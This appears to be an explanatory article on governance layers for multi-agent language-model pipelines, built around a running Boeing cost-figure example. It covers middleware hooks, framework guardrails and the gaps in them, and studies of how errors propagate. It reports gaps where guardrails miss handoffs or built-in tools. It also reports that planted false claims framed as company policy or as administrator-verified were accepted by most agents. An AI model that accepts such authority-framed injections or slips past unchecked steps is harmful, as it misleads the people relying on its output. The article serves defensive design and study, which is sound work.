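# Governance layers for multi-agent language-model pipelines: limiting context, checking each step and recording provenance

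## What is a governance layer above a pipeline of language-model agents?

A governance layer is software that sits between language models and the programs that use them. It intercepts the text and commands that pass in either direction and applies rules to them, without changing the models. "Governance" here means rules written as code in one organisation's system, not law or public policy. The layer matters most where several models work in sequence, because a mistake by the first can pass through all the others to the reader.

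### Agents, pipelines and a running example

A language model produces text in response to its context, which is all the text it has received up to that point, including instructions, documents and earlier messages. An agent is a language model running in a program that gives it a role and, usually, some means of acting. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building AI agents* lists three parts of an agent: the model, the instructions, and the tools, which are outside functions the agent can use to look up or change something. Typically the model only writes a request that names a tool and its arguments, and the surrounding program carries it out, so other code can intervene before the request is executed.

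A pipeline is several agents arranged so that the output of one becomes input to another. An artifact is anything passed between them, such as a table, a paragraph or a plan, and a handoff is the point where it passes. OpenAI's *Orchestration and handoffs* uses "handoff" more narrowly, to mean that control of a conversation moves to a specialist agent. It distinguishes this from a manager agent calling specialists as tools and writing the reply itself. The wider sense used here covers both arrangements, since either can pass on a wrong number.

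*The Hallucination Snowball* (Singh and Pawar, 2026), an experiment on how errors spread, opens with a case that will be the example throughout. Four agents produce a report on Boeing. A researcher extracts figures from the company's filings, an analyst computes year-on-year changes from those figures, a writer turns the analysis into prose, and a reviewer approves the result. Boeing's cost of goods sold, the direct cost of making what it sells, was $63.1 billion, but the researcher reports $71.2 billion, about 13% too high.

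The analyst takes the $71.2 billion figure and computes an 8.3% increase on the previous year. The writer then says Boeing faces "significant cost headwinds" and attributes the rise to supply chain disruptions. The reviewer has no source documents, so it can only check whether the report is internally consistent. It is, and the reviewer passes it as "well-structured analysis with sound reasoning". The figure is 13% too high, and by the example's own numbers the rise the writer explains did not happen. An 8.3% rise to $71.2 billion implies about $65.7 billion the year before, and the true $63.1 billion would be a fall of about 4% from that.

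After the first mistake, every agent here followed its instructions. The analyst divided correctly, and the reviewer judged consistency accurately. Each agent received only the previous agent's text, with no record of where a figure came from or how sure anyone was of it.

### Where software can intercept the pipeline

Middleware is code that runs between the parts of a program and can inspect or alter what they exchange. An agent pipeline has four natural places for it.

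| Point | What passes there | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Before a model call | The context assembled for the agent | The filing pages on their way to the researcher |
| After a model call | The model's fresh output | "$71.2B" appears for the first time |
| Before a tool call | The name of a tool and its arguments | The researcher's request for a filing, perhaps for the wrong year |
| At a handoff | A finished artifact | "$71.2B" on its way to the analyst |

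Current frameworks expose most of these points directly. LangChain's *Custom middleware* describes six hooks where developers can attach code. Four run before and after an agent's whole run and before and after each model call. The other two wrap around a model call or a tool call, and can run the call once, skip it, or repeat it after a failure. Microsoft's *Agent Middleware* describes three kinds of middleware, for agent runs, tool calls and model calls. All three can stop execution early or replace the result. One of Microsoft's samples discards an agent's weather report and substitutes a cheerful one.

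None of LangChain's six hooks is specific to handoffs. A developer can still check a handoff using the hooks at the end of the researcher's run or the start of the analyst's run, because the handoff happens between those two points. The order of stacked middleware also matters. LangChain runs the hooks before a call in list order and the hooks after it in reverse, so the first piece of middleware in the list handles the output last. If a number-checker comes after a formatter in the list, it checks the figures before the formatter rounds them.

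A governance layer differs from a prompt-level control, which is a rule written into an agent's instructions, such as "report only figures that appear in the filing". The model may or may not follow that rule. A hook in the governance layer runs whenever execution reaches it, but what it achieves depends entirely on its code.

### What built-in guardrails cover

Several frameworks include ready-made checks called guardrails, but those in OpenAI's kit do not cover every step of a pipeline. According to OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review*, input guardrails check only the input to the first agent, and output guardrails check only the output of the last one. A tool guardrail covers only the function tools the developer has attached it to.

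If the four agents that produce the Boeing report are linked by OpenAI's handoffs in a single run, an input guardrail checks the user's request before any figure exists. An output guardrail checks the approved report, after a percentage and a causal explanation have been built on the figure. Neither runs at the three handoffs in between. If the developer instead starts each agent as a separate run, every agent is both first and last in its own workflow, so by the same rule its guardrails should run at every step.

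OpenAI's guardrails have two further gaps. OpenAI's *Guardrails* states that tool guardrails apply to functions the developer has defined, but not to OpenAI's hosted tools or its built-in tools for operating a computer, running shell commands and applying code patches. Input guardrails run alongside the model by default, which saves time, but the model may already have used a tool by the time the guardrail detects a problem. Developers can change a setting to make the model wait until the guardrail has finished.

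OpenAI's kit lets a developer add checks to a handoff by requiring the agent that hands over to supply structured data. The software parses this data against a declared format, then calls a function the developer chooses. The parsing would accept 71.2 as readily as 63.1, since both are numbers, but the function could check whether the number is correct. Human approval also extends beyond the first agent, because a call to a tool marked as needing approval pauses the run wherever in the workflow it arises. Approval applies only to tool calls, however, so a false sentence in an analyst's summary would not trigger it.

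CrewAI, another framework for building teams of agents, can check output at the handoff between tasks. A developer can attach a guardrail to any task, and CrewAI's *Tasks* specifies that the guardrail validates the output before the next task receives it. If the check fails, the agent gets the error message and tries again, up to three times by default. The guardrail can be a function or a sentence of plain English. If it is a sentence, the agent's own language model judges whether the output satisfies it. This is a simple LLM judge, a language model that assesses a model's output.

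The feature is optional, and the developer has to decide what it checks. CrewAI's sample functions count words, look for profanity and test whether the output is valid JSON (a standard data format). The figure "$71.2B" passes all of them. A plain-English guardrail can forbid "unverified claims", but as CrewAI describes the procedure, the judge receives the output and the criteria, not Boeing's filing. Whether built-in guardrails cover handoffs depends on the framework, and even where they do, the developer has to write any check that a figure is true.

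### What the three functions do to the wrong figure

The first function, context scoping, means deciding in software which information and tools each agent may receive. Scoping can prevent some errors. If the researcher chose the wrong figure because the filing sets several years and several cost lines side by side, supplying only the income statement for the right year would remove some of the wrong numbers. Scoping also affects whether a reviewer can catch an error, because the reviewer needs that page to notice the problem with the $63.1 billion figure. Singh and Pawar's reviewer had so little context that it could have detected the error only by guessing what was plausible, which is a reason not to equate scoping with giving agents less.

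Framework defaults determine much of what each agent receives. In OpenAI's kit, the agent that takes over sees the entire conversation history unless the developer adds a filter, according to OpenAI's notes in the code. In CrewAI, one task's output passes automatically to the next, and developers can use the `context` setting to list which earlier outputs a task should get. With OpenAI's default, the reviewer might still see the filing, buried in the rest of the history, if the researcher had read it into the same conversation, whereas with CrewAI's default the reviewer gets the writer's prose.

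A gate is a check at a handoff or before an action. It can pass an item, hold it, return it to the agent that made it, or block it. A gate between the researcher and the analyst, with access to the filing, looks up cost of goods sold, finds 63.1 where the artifact has 71.2, and returns the artifact or stops the run. The error is harder to catch if the same gate is placed after the writer, because by then it has also affected the "8.3%" figure and a sentence about supply chains, neither of which appears in the filing.

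Gates can fail too, so someone has to decide what happens when they do. For cybersecurity work, OpenAI advises developers to fail closed, which means holding the action if the review times out or is unavailable. LangChain's general advice is that errors in middleware should not crash the agent. If a developer follows that advice by ignoring the error and carrying on, the gate fails open, and the $71.2 billion goes through unchecked when the lookup service is down.

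Provenance, the third function, is the record of which sources, agents and steps produced an artifact. It does not keep the wrong figure out of the report, but it helps people trace and correct it. For the Boeing report, a minimal record has four entries: the researcher took "$71.2B" from a specific page of a filing; the analyst derived "8.3%" from that figure and last year's; the writer built a paragraph on both; and the reviewer approved the paragraph. A reader who doubts the 8.3% can follow the entries back to the page and see that it says $63.1 billion. Anyone who has found the error can also use the record to list what else needs correcting.

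In *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026) call a chain of this kind "decision–action lineage" and ask for one entry per handoff. They present the phrase as their own working term. Terms in this field vary, and "lineage" and "provenance" often mean the same thing. The first entry above accurately records where a false number came from, so a complete record is not evidence that the information in it is correct.

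### Checking permission and checking truth

Much of what vendors offer as agent governance addresses a different problem from the one in the Boeing report. *Governance at the Speed of Agents* (Siddique, 2026) presents Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit, which plugs into the middleware points described above. The toolkit checks every tool call, resource access and message between agents against a policy, allows or denies it, and records the decision in an audit log. In the sample code, a loan assistant has three tools, which check a credit score, look up rates and approve a small loan. A guard allows only the first two, so the assistant cannot approve a loan whatever its model outputs.

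Under such a policy, the Boeing pipeline would still produce an incorrect report. The researcher is allowed to read filings and send messages to the analyst, so the policy permits both the read and the message containing "$71.2B", and the log shows no violation. Siddique describes no step that compares a statement with its source, and the toolkit's stated purpose does not require one.

The two kinds of check need different inputs. Checking whether an action is permitted requires only the action and the policy, and the software already has both. This is why Siddique can claim that a decision takes under a tenth of a millisecond and that the answer is the same every time. Checking whether a statement is true requires something to compare it with, and in many pipelines nobody has the right answer because the pipeline was built to find it. Financial filings are easier to check because the true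 figure is printed in the document.

Some permission rules resemble truth checks but don't test whether a statement is true. A $1,000 cap on transfers only tests whether the amount exceeds the agent's authority. A rule that every figure must carry a citation only tests the form of a statement, so "$71.2B" with a reference to the right filing passes even if the figure is wrong. Permission checks are still useful because they can prevent harm that a fact-checker would not, such as an agent deleting a database or emailing a customer's records. A central part of Darapaneni and colleagues' scheme is "action control", meaning rules on what an agent may infer, use and do at the moment it acts. But a buyer who reads that a product evaluates every message between agents could easily assume that it catches errors in them, even if it only checks permissions.

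### Older engineering practices

None of the three functions is new to software engineering. Acceptance tests state in advance what software must do before the customer accepts it, and a release that fails them does not ship. A gate applies the same idea to a single artifact. Engineers who run data pipelines put checks between stages, for missing values, wrong types or numbers outside an expected range, so that a faulty table does not feed the next job. Distributed tracing was developed for systems in which one user's request passes through many services. Each request carries an identifier, and each service logs its part under that identifier so that an engineer can later reconstruct the route. Provenance records use the same structure. These methods only partly carry over to language-model pipelines, as the Boeing figure shows. A range check would probably pass $71.2 billion, which is a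 plausible cost for a company of Boeing's size. A trace shows that the analyst ran after the researcher and how long it took, but it does not show that "8.3%" depends on "$71.2B" unless someone adds that information. Acceptance tests usually assume that software behaves the same way every time, but a language model given the same filing twice may read it correctly only once.

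## How do errors travel from one agent to the next?

The simplest way to estimate a pipeline's success rate is to multiply the success rates of its agents. If five agents work in sequence and each does its step correctly 90% of the time, the pipeline gets everything right in 59% of runs (0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59). With twenty such agents, the figure falls to 12%.

This calculation assumes that a mistake by one agent does not change the chance of a mistake by another. But agents in a pipeline often run on the same model, so they may well fail on the same cases. If all five failed on the same tenth of the tasks, the pipeline would succeed 90% of the time. The calculation also assumes that no later agent repairs an earlier mistake, and repairs would also raise the figure. So 59% probably understates how often a run ends correctly. It also doesn't measure how bad the failed runs are, because a run with one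 misspelt name counts the same as the Boeing report. Researchers study what happens to errors by inserting known ones and tracking them through the pipeline.

### How a wrong figure becomes harder to find

Singh and Pawar did this with the four agents from their Boeing example in the previous section, all running on GPT-4o-mini. The questions came from FinanceBench, a public set of questions about company filings with expert answers, and 140 were usable. After the researcher agent finished, a script altered 346 figures in its output, two or three per question. It shifted dollar amounts and other large numbers by 15–40%, and percentages by 3–12 percentage points.

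Singh and Pawar then ran two detectors on every agent's output. One was GPT-4o, prompted to act as a forensic auditor but without access to the filings. The other was a program that compared numbers with the reference answers, the supporting evidence and the researcher's original text. Because the program had the reference answers, its results show roughly the best that number matching could do.

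| Output checked | GPT-4o judge | Number matcher | At least one of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher | 72.0% | 91.9% | 97.7% |
| Analyst | 60.4% | 73.1% | 84.4% |
| Writer | 53.2% | 65.0% | 76.3% |
| Reviewer | 50.9% | 67.1% | 76.3% |

Most of the drop in the judge's detection rate occurs where agents change the form of the information. A checker can verify a raw figure by looking up one line in a filing. Once the analyst converts that figure to "8.3%", the checker also needs the previous year's figure and has to redo the division. Once the writer turns the percentage into "significant cost headwinds", the checker must first work out which numbers the phrase is based on. The detection rate drops by 11.6 points between researcher and analyst, but by only 2.3 points at the reviewer's step, because the reviewer mostly edits.

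Singh and Pawar state that every inserted error was detectable at stage one, but their own 97.7% detection rate means that neither detector found 8 of the 346 errors in the researcher's text. Their appendix lists seven errors that both detectors missed there and at least one found later. The data support the weaker claim that at least one detector found each error at one or more of the four stages. Twelve errors that went undetected in the writer's text became detectable again in the reviewer's, so the loss of detectability is not always permanent.

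The falling rates are also hard to interpret because Singh and Pawar divide by all 346 errors at every stage, including any that an agent has already dropped or corrected and that a detector therefore cannot find. This probably affects the rates, since in a separate experiment with Gemini 2.5 Flash, 60.7% of the errors were still in the final report when nothing checked the handoffs, and the agents had corrected 26.6%. Some of the 82 errors that Singh and Pawar describe as surviving undetected in the final output may therefore have been dropped or corrected earlier.

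A second experiment tested whether a better judge would solve the problem. Singh and Pawar gave several models the researcher's output, where errors are easiest to find, again without the filings. Llama 3 70B caught 51.4% of the errors, Gemini 2.5 Flash 72.5%, DeepSeek-V3.2 75.7% and Qwen3.5-397B 87.0%. Qwen caught 98.0% of altered percentages but 85.6% of altered dollar amounts, and Llama caught 71.4% and 49.3%. A profit margin that is ten points too high often looks odd, but a large company's costs could plausibly be 20% higher than they are.

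Singh and Pawar conclude that a judge without sources faces a structural ceiling on what it can catch. Their argument is sound for any single plausible figure, but the experiment does not show where that ceiling is, since the best model beat the weakest by 35 points. They also do not report how often the judges flagged correct figures, and a judge that flags nearly everything would score well on this test. They estimate that Qwen's detection rate would fall to 60–65% by the last stage, but they projected this from GPT-4o's decline and did not measure it. The Boeing error, at about 13%, is smaller than any dollar error in the experiment, so errors like it may be harder to catch than these rates suggest.

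### A model borrowed from epidemiology

In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) treat a false claim like an infection. An agent has adopted the claim if its output states the claim or depends on it. The probability that agent i has adopted the claim at message round t is sᵢ(t), and the average of this probability over all agents is the coverage, S(t).

The model has two rates. The spread rate, β, is the probability that an agent that has adopted the claim passes it to a given reader in one round. The decay rate, δ, is the probability that an agent drops the claim in one round, through forgetting, self-correction or an outside check.

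Suppose agent i reads agent j. The chance that j passes on the claim in this round is β·sⱼ(t), and the chance that it does not is 1 − β·sⱼ(t). If agent i reads several agents and they act independently, multiplying these last terms gives the chance that none of them passes on the claim. The chance that at least one does is therefore

fᵢ(t) = 1 − ∏ⱼ (1 − β·sⱼ(t))

With β = 0.4 and two upstream agents that have each adopted the claim with probability 0.5, this comes to 1 − 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.36. The rule for the next round is then

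sᵢ(t+1) = (1 − δ)·sᵢ(t) + (1 − sᵢ(t))·fᵢ(t)

The part before the plus sign covers an agent that had already adopted the claim and keeps it, and the part after covers an agent that newly adopts it.

Early on, when every sᵢ is small, the rule simplifies. The factor 1 − sᵢ(t) is close to 1, and fᵢ(t) is close to the plain sum of the terms β·sⱼ(t). The network can be written as a matrix A, with a 1 in row i and column j if agent i reads agent j, and a 0 otherwise. For all agents together,

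s(t+1) ≈ [(1 − δ)I + βA]·s(t)

where I is the identity matrix, which carries each agent's own value forward. Repeating this multiplication many times makes the claim grow or shrink by a factor of about (1 − δ) + βρ(A) per round. Here ρ(A) is the spectral radius of A, the largest absolute value among its eigenvalues. It measures how strongly messages circulate: ρ(A) is 1 for two agents that read each other and 4 for five agents that all read one another. The claim grows if the factor exceeds 1, which gives the condition

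βρ(A) > δ

To estimate the rates, Xie and colleagues planted a random codeword in networks of five agents and counted an agent as infected if its output contained the codeword. They ran 20 trials of five rounds for each arrangement. The table uses their values for β, δ and coverage, and ρ(A) follows from the networks they describe.

| Arrangement | β | δ | ρ(A) | βρ(A) | Final coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
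| Hub exchanging messages with four others | 0.67 | 0.000 | 2 | 1.34 | 100% |
| One-way chain | 0.92 | 0.005 | 0 | 0 | 92.0% |
| Chain with random links back | 0.85 | 0.020 | 0 to 1.73 | 0 to 1.47 | 82.3% |
| Every agent reads every other | 0.37 | 0.025 | 4 | 1.48 | 98.2% |

### Why the condition fails for a one-way pipeline

The condition is misleading for the chain in the table's second row, which is the arrangement closest to the Boeing pipeline. Xie and colleagues link each agent only to the next, so no message can return to an agent that has already handled it, and ρ(A) is exactly zero. That makes βρ(A) zero, which is less than δ, so the condition predicts no growth, but the codeword reached 92% coverage.

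The condition describes whether a claim keeps growing as it circulates, so it doesn't apply to a one-way chain, where an error can do its damage in a single pass. The full update rule handles this case correctly. If only the first of the five agents starts with the claim, the fitted rates give the second agent a 92% chance of adopting it after one round, the third an 85% chance after two, and the fifth a 72% chance after four. Average coverage after four rounds is about 93%, close to what Xie and colleagues observed. For a sequential pipeline, then, β is the useful number. If each agent runs only once, the chance that an error survives k handoffs is roughly β^k.

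The fitted rates call for caution. A random codeword gives an agent nothing to disagree with, so a decay rate near zero does not show that agents would also leave a doubtful figure uncorrected. The study counted literal appearances of the codeword, so an agent that quoted it to reject it would have counted as infected. The model has two parameters fitted to four data points per arrangement, and it starts every agent at the coverage seen after the first round instead of starting with one infected agent. Xie and colleagues call their risk ratio, βρ(A)/δ, a theoretical heuristic, not a calibrated predictor.

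They also tested six agent frameworks with a more realistic error, an outdated but plausible notice that a data source had moved. They placed the notice in the system instructions of the first agent to receive work. In five frameworks every agent adopted it, even in teams with a reviewer. In the sixth, LangChain, where four agents ran in a one-way sequence, an average of 89.2% of agents adopted it. But developers use system instructions to tell a model what to do, so an error placed there has much more influence than a mistake in another agent's table.

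When Xie and colleagues inserted a false claim as an ordinary message, whether it reached the final output depended mainly on its wording. A plainly stated claim got through in close to 0% of runs in almost every setting. The main exception was the MetaGPT framework on mathematics problems, at 46.7%. In LangChain, a plainly stated claim got through in 0% to 3.3% of runs, depending on the task, but this rose to between 85% and 96.7% when the claim was presented as company policy or as verified by an administrator. Agents evidently discard many unsupported claims but accept the same claims when they appear authorised. The researcher's "$71.2B" is probably closer to the authorised kind, because it comes from the agent whose job is to extract figures and the analyst has no reason to question it.

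How far an error spreads also depends on where it starts. In two frameworks built around a manager, an error planted in the manager spread to every agent. An error planted in a worker reached 15.9% of agents in CrewAI and 9.7% in LangGraph. In a sequence, the first agent has the same influence as a manager because every later agent works from its output. Xie and colleagues also found that intervening at step two left 1.0 rounds of contaminated text, while intervening at step six left 3.9. The measure makes this result almost automatic because it counts what the agents produced before the intervention.

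### When later agents repair errors

Passing an answer through several agents can also improve it. In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) let errors arise on their own in 500 runs on ten topics, including photosynthesis, vaccines and the Roman Empire. Half of the runs used two agents and half used three, drawn from GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3 70B. Each agent received the original question and all earlier answers, then wrote a new version.

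The researchers split each answer into single claims and rated each claim from 0 (supported) to 1 (unsupported). The rating combined similarity to a set of reference facts with an LLM judge's assessment. In the three-agent runs, the average score fell from 0.422 for the first agent to 0.272 for the last, so the final answers contained fewer unsupported claims. Factual accuracy, which was measured separately, fell slightly from 0.789 to 0.769.

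Much of that improvement may come from the choice of models rather than the handoffs. GPT-5.3's average score over all the main runs, 0.417564, is identical to the average for first agents, and Llama's, 0.272413, is identical to the average for third agents. This indicates that GPT-5.3 always went first and Llama always went third, so the headline comparison is between a high-scoring model and a low-scoring one.

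Jamshidi and colleagues also ran the three models in all six possible orders, which helps to separate the two explanations. The final score was 0.263 or 0.271 when Llama came last, 0.286 or 0.304 when DeepSeek did, and 0.326 or 0.338 when GPT-5.3 did, so the choice of last model matters a good deal. But GPT-5.3 scored only about 0.33 when it went last, against 0.418 when it went first. Seeing two earlier answers therefore seems to have lowered the same model's score by about 0.09, a little over half of the 0.15 drop in the headline result. GPT-5.3's factual accuracy hardly differed between the two positions, which suggests that the small accuracy loss in the main runs was also largely due to differences between models.

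Jamshidi and colleagues also matched claims between consecutive answers to see what had happened to each one:

| What happened to the claim | Share of claims |
|---|---|
| Corrected | 35.2% |
| Still wrong | 21.3% |
| Weakened, so closer to the facts | 19.4% |
| Deleted | 11.4% |
| More wrong than before | 7.3% |
| Correct before, then distorted or removed | 3.8% |
| Changed in meaning | 1.6% |

Corrections outnumber amplified errors by almost five to one. However, deletions also lower the score, so an answer can become safer by becoming shorter. The scoring method is also open to doubt. When Jamshidi and colleagues removed the step that splits answers into claims, the score rose from 0.272 to 0.338, which they count as evidence that the step reduces errors. But as they describe it, the step is used to score the answers, not to write them, so the change may only show that a different scorer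 gives a different score. They also report two scores, 0.333 and 0.352, for the same comparison method, a single model that answers from retrieved documents.

These results conflict with Singh and Pawar's less than they seem to. A language model's training covers photosynthesis well, so each agent can use that training to correct the previous answer, and each one still has the original question. The analyst in the financial pipeline works only from the researcher's text, and general training on companies is not enough to establish that Boeing's cost was $63.1 billion. The agents in that pipeline still corrected some errors. Only two or three figures per question were wrong, so the agents may have detected them because they were inconsistent with the correct ones. Whether errors grow or shrink along a pipeline seems to depend largely on whether later agents can check earlier output against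 independent information.

### What the receiving agent does with a message

An agent may have the evidence it needs and still not use it. *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers* (2026) studies a single handoff in which the receiving agent has enough evidence to correct another agent's wrong answer. The receivers often switched to that same wrong answer, whereas ordinary confusion would have produced a scatter of different mistakes. When the receivers reasoned step by step, some cited the correct evidence and still adopted the other agent's conclusion. Giving the reviewer Boeing's filing would make a correction possible, but the reviewer might still defer to the report.

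Receivers can also introduce errors. *Estimation of Propagated Risk in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) distinguishes an error that the receiver passes on, an error that it corrects, and a correct answer that it wrongly overrides. The multiplication at the start doesn't account for corrections, and the infection model leaves out the possibility of an agent wrongly overriding a correct answer. The paper's method therefore estimates separately how a correct sender and an incorrect sender change the receiver's risk of error.

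Agents appear to differ enough in how they respond to faulty input that the differences are worth measuring. Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, measured these responses in individual agents and used them to predict how vulnerable a whole system would be. They tested the predictions on six workflows, ten sets of knowledge and reasoning tasks, and three models from the Qwen family. The predicted ranking of test conditions had a correlation of 0.84 with the observed ranking, where 1 would be a perfect match, compared with 0.47 for a regression without the agent-level measurements. Because all three models come from one family, it is unclear how well the result applies to pipelines that mix models from different developers.

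When an agent reports another agent's error, the report can be miscounted as a new error because it repeats the wrong information. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (2026) describes three agents planning a trip, one of which has been given the wrong destination and airport code. If another agent reports that the booking names the wrong airport, its message also names that airport, and the LLM judge counted such reports as hallucinations. In a propagation experiment, the same mistake would make a team look worse the more errors its agents caught.

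### Failures in runs without inserted errors

Inserting errors shows how mistakes spread, but not which mistakes agents make when nobody interferes. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) examined records of seven agent frameworks at work and developed a taxonomy of 14 failure modes in three categories. According to the paper's conference version, they built the taxonomy from a close reading of 150 traces (complete logs of a run), then applied it to a dataset of more than 1,600.

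- System design issues include an agent that disobeys its task or its role.
- Inter-agent misalignment includes an agent that drifts away from the task or ignores what another agent has told it.
- Task verification covers missing or inadequate checks of the output.

*The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) matches these categories to three places where a check could go: the instructions each agent receives, the handoffs, and the criteria for accepting the final result. The Boeing report fits best under task verification, because the reviewer approved a figure it could not check. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a similar case in forecasting, where a sequential pipeline gave a confident probability although its later stages had not checked whether the evidence from earlier stages had any substance.

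People can apply the taxonomy fairly consistently. *Aegis* (2025), which uses the same 14 modes to generate labelled failures, cites Cemri and colleagues' agreement scores as 0.88 between human annotators and 0.77 between humans and the language model that labelled traces. On this scale, 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. However, the labels apply to whole traces, so a run with one failed handoff gets the same label as a run with ten, and the label does not show whether a later agent repaired the damage.

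*Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* (2026) tries to estimate from these labels how often a handoff goes off target. It assumes that each handoff does so with probability q, independently of the others, so a run with h handoffs contains at least one such failure with probability 1 − (1 − q)^h. It puts the chance that a single handoff stays on target at between 94.4% and 97.7%, depending on which failure modes count. At those rates, between 32% and 63% of runs with 20 handoffs would have none go off target. The formula also implies that runs with more handoffs should fail more often, which makes the independence assumption at least partly testable, but only with logs that identify each handoff. The study excludes all 597 traces from the AG2 framework, more than a third of the dataset, because 95% of them do not show where one agent stops and the next begins.

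## What do complete governance layers look like?

Few published designs combine context scoping, gates and provenance in one layer. Attaguile proposes one, the Distributed Coherence-Governed Reasoning Architecture (*DCGRA*), in a blog post that accompanies a preprint. *Verify-Gated Completion as Admission Control in a Governed Multi-Agent Runtime* (Nguyen and Tran, 2026) describes a running system built around a single gate that decides whether a task counts as finished. Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit, the permission checker introduced earlier, covers the actions agents take. *Governance-Aware Agent Telemetry for Closed-Loop Enforcement in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Pathak and Jain, 2026) presents GAAT, which enforces rules using the activity records that agents send out as they run.

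| Design | What it intercepts | What decides | What it records | Published tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DCGRA | Every artifact before it moves on | A weighted score, then a person after repeated failures | An address for each accepted artifact | None in the post |
| Verify-gated runtime | Claims that a task is finished | A verifier that cannot edit the work | Structured files and an event log for each claim | 1,801 verification events, 17 of them from production |
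| Agent Governance Toolkit | Tool calls, resource access, messages between agents | The developer's rules | Each attempted action and the decision on it | Speed and software tests |
| GAAT | Activity records from each agent operation | 25 rules and the agent's past violations | Signed records, including the path data took | 250 planted violations; 12,000 recorded traces |

### DCGRA: one score for each artifact

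Attaguile describes the system as five components, S = (F, A, C, T, P). F is the context field, which sets what an agent may work with, and A is the agent's reasoning. C is the function that scores each output, T is the set of minimum scores for each domain, and P is the set of governance policies. The design could work with models from several vendors.

The context field has five parts: the permitted sources, the domain's concepts, a "grounding vector space", limits on retrieval, and policy rules. This vector space represents texts as lists of numbers so that software can measure how close two passages are in meaning. For the researcher in the Boeing pipeline, the field might contain one income statement, a definition of cost of goods sold, and a rule against retrieving anything else.

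Each turn runs as a loop:

1. The agent answers a query using its context field.
2. The software scores the answer against that field.
3. If the score reaches the threshold, the software gives the answer an address, stores it and forwards it.
4. If the score is too low, the software revises the field and the agent tries again.
5. After a set number of attempts, the case goes to a person.

Step 4 changes the agent's context, not the answer. The software scores the next answer against the revised field, so the revision also changes the standard for that answer. If a revision added a news article with the wrong cost figure to the permitted sources, the wrong figure would look supported.

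The coherence score is a weighted sum of five terms:

CS = w₁·SC + w₂·TS + w₃·RC + w₄·(1 − UAD) + w₅·(1 − CD)

SC is sequencing coherence, TS is terminology stability, and RC is relational continuity. All three describe how coherent the text is. UAD is the density of unsupported assumptions, and CD is the density of contradictions. The formula subtracts each of these two from 1 because a higher density means a worse artifact. Attaguile names the terms but gives no procedure for measuring them.

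Suppose all five weights are 0.2 and the threshold is 0.8. An artifact gets perfect marks on four of the terms, but 60% of its assumptions have no support. Its score is

0.2 + 0.2 + 0.2 + 0.2 × (1 − 0.6) + 0.2 = 0.88

so the artifact passes. If every assumption were unsupported, the score would be exactly 0.80, and it would still pass, because the loop accepts any score equal to or above the threshold.

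Attaguile suggests that medical and legal users weight unsupported claims more heavily, but this helps only up to a point. When the other terms are perfect, the score is 1 − w₄·UAD, so rejecting the 60% artifact requires w₄ to exceed one third. Even if w₄ were 1, an artifact with 20% unsupported assumptions would still reach 0.8. The Boeing case is harder still, because the researcher might report twenty figures and get only one wrong. If a scorer compared all of them with the filing and correctly marked "$71.2B" as unsupported, UAD would be 5% and the equal-weight score 0.99. A separate limit on unsupported claims, which no other term could offset, would avoid the problem.

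Each accepted artifact receives an address called a HexID, such as MED.G3.WC7.A2.T4.V1. Its parts identify the domain (medicine), grid level, worker cell, agent, turn and version. A worker cell has two reasoning agents and a third node that reconciles their answers. Cells report to a domain-level synthesiser. When an artifact moves to another domain, such as from medicine to finance, the software scores it again by the receiving domain's standards.

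The worker cell may help the Boeing report more than the score would. Two agents reading the same filing separately might return $71.2 billion and $63.1 billion, and the disagreement would show that something is wrong, but not which figure is right. Two copies of one model could also make the same mistake.

Attaguile claims that the addresses make provenance chains computable, but an address alone records where in the system an artifact was made, not what it was made from. An address for "8.3%" would identify the analyst and the turn, but the link back to "$71.2B" would have to be stored separately. The published loop gives rejected drafts no address. The post reports no experiment, and Attaguile invites readers to challenge and test the design.

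### The verify-gated runtime: eleven conditions, all required

Nguyen and Tran avoid the averaging problem by using conditions that cannot offset one another. A working agent may only claim that a task is complete. A separate verifier accepts the claim if all eleven conditions hold:

- The claim matches the current objective and success criteria, declares the work fully done, and comes with evidence above a set minimum.
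- The task has a clear owner, up-to-date shared facts and no unresolved blocker.
- The verifier ran in the required mode, any difficult task went through the prescribed escalation, and someone dealt with serious warnings.
- No recovery is still in progress, and no veto is active.

The design fails closed, so missing or ambiguous information keeps the claim out. A claim that fails can be labeled "blocked" if the task is recoverable or "failed" if the task cannot safely continue. A third label, "skipped", is for cases where verification did not release the claim and the system has not yet decided what to do next. Without that label, these cases would be left out of the statistics as missing data.

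The verifier can read the work but not change it. Nguyen and Tran point out that if it quietly repaired a faulty result and then approved it, nobody could tell checking from repair in the log. A blocked task goes back with a named owner and a next action, and has to pass the gate again.

State moves through the system in packets, which are structured files with an owner and a version. A claim packet records what the agent says it has finished. An evidence packet lists supporting references and what is missing. Agents may not write a claim packet after the answer has gone out. Each later event carries the identifiers of the packets it is based on, so an auditor can reconstruct which evidence the verifier had when it accepted a claim.

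The system also does some context scoping. A component that Nguyen and Tran call the context compiler prepares a different package for each role, so an agent that retrieves evidence gets the research question but not the full working context. In the version they examined, some main paths through the system did not go through the compiler.

For the Boeing report, only the evidence condition bears on whether the figure is true. If that condition requires only a reference to the filing, "$71.2B" passes, but if it also requires looking the number up, the verifier can block the claim. Nguyen and Tran say their design does not replace deterministic checks where those are available.

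### Why 99.5% is not a reliability rate

Of the 1,800 verification events with a known outcome, 1,791 (99.5%) ended in success. Nguyen and Tran describe this rate as an accounting measure, and there are several reasons not to treat it as more than that.

One task can produce several events. If the verifier blocks a claim and accepts it after a repair, that task adds one blocked event and one success. A success means only that the gate let the claim through, so a gate that accepted everything would score 100%. Nobody independently checked whether the accepted work was correct.

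The events are also mostly artificial. Of 1,801 events, including one with no recorded outcome, 1,784 came from tests, drills and other non-production activity, and 1,762 came from a single burst of reporting. Of the 17 production events, nine succeeded and eight were blocked, a success rate of 53%.

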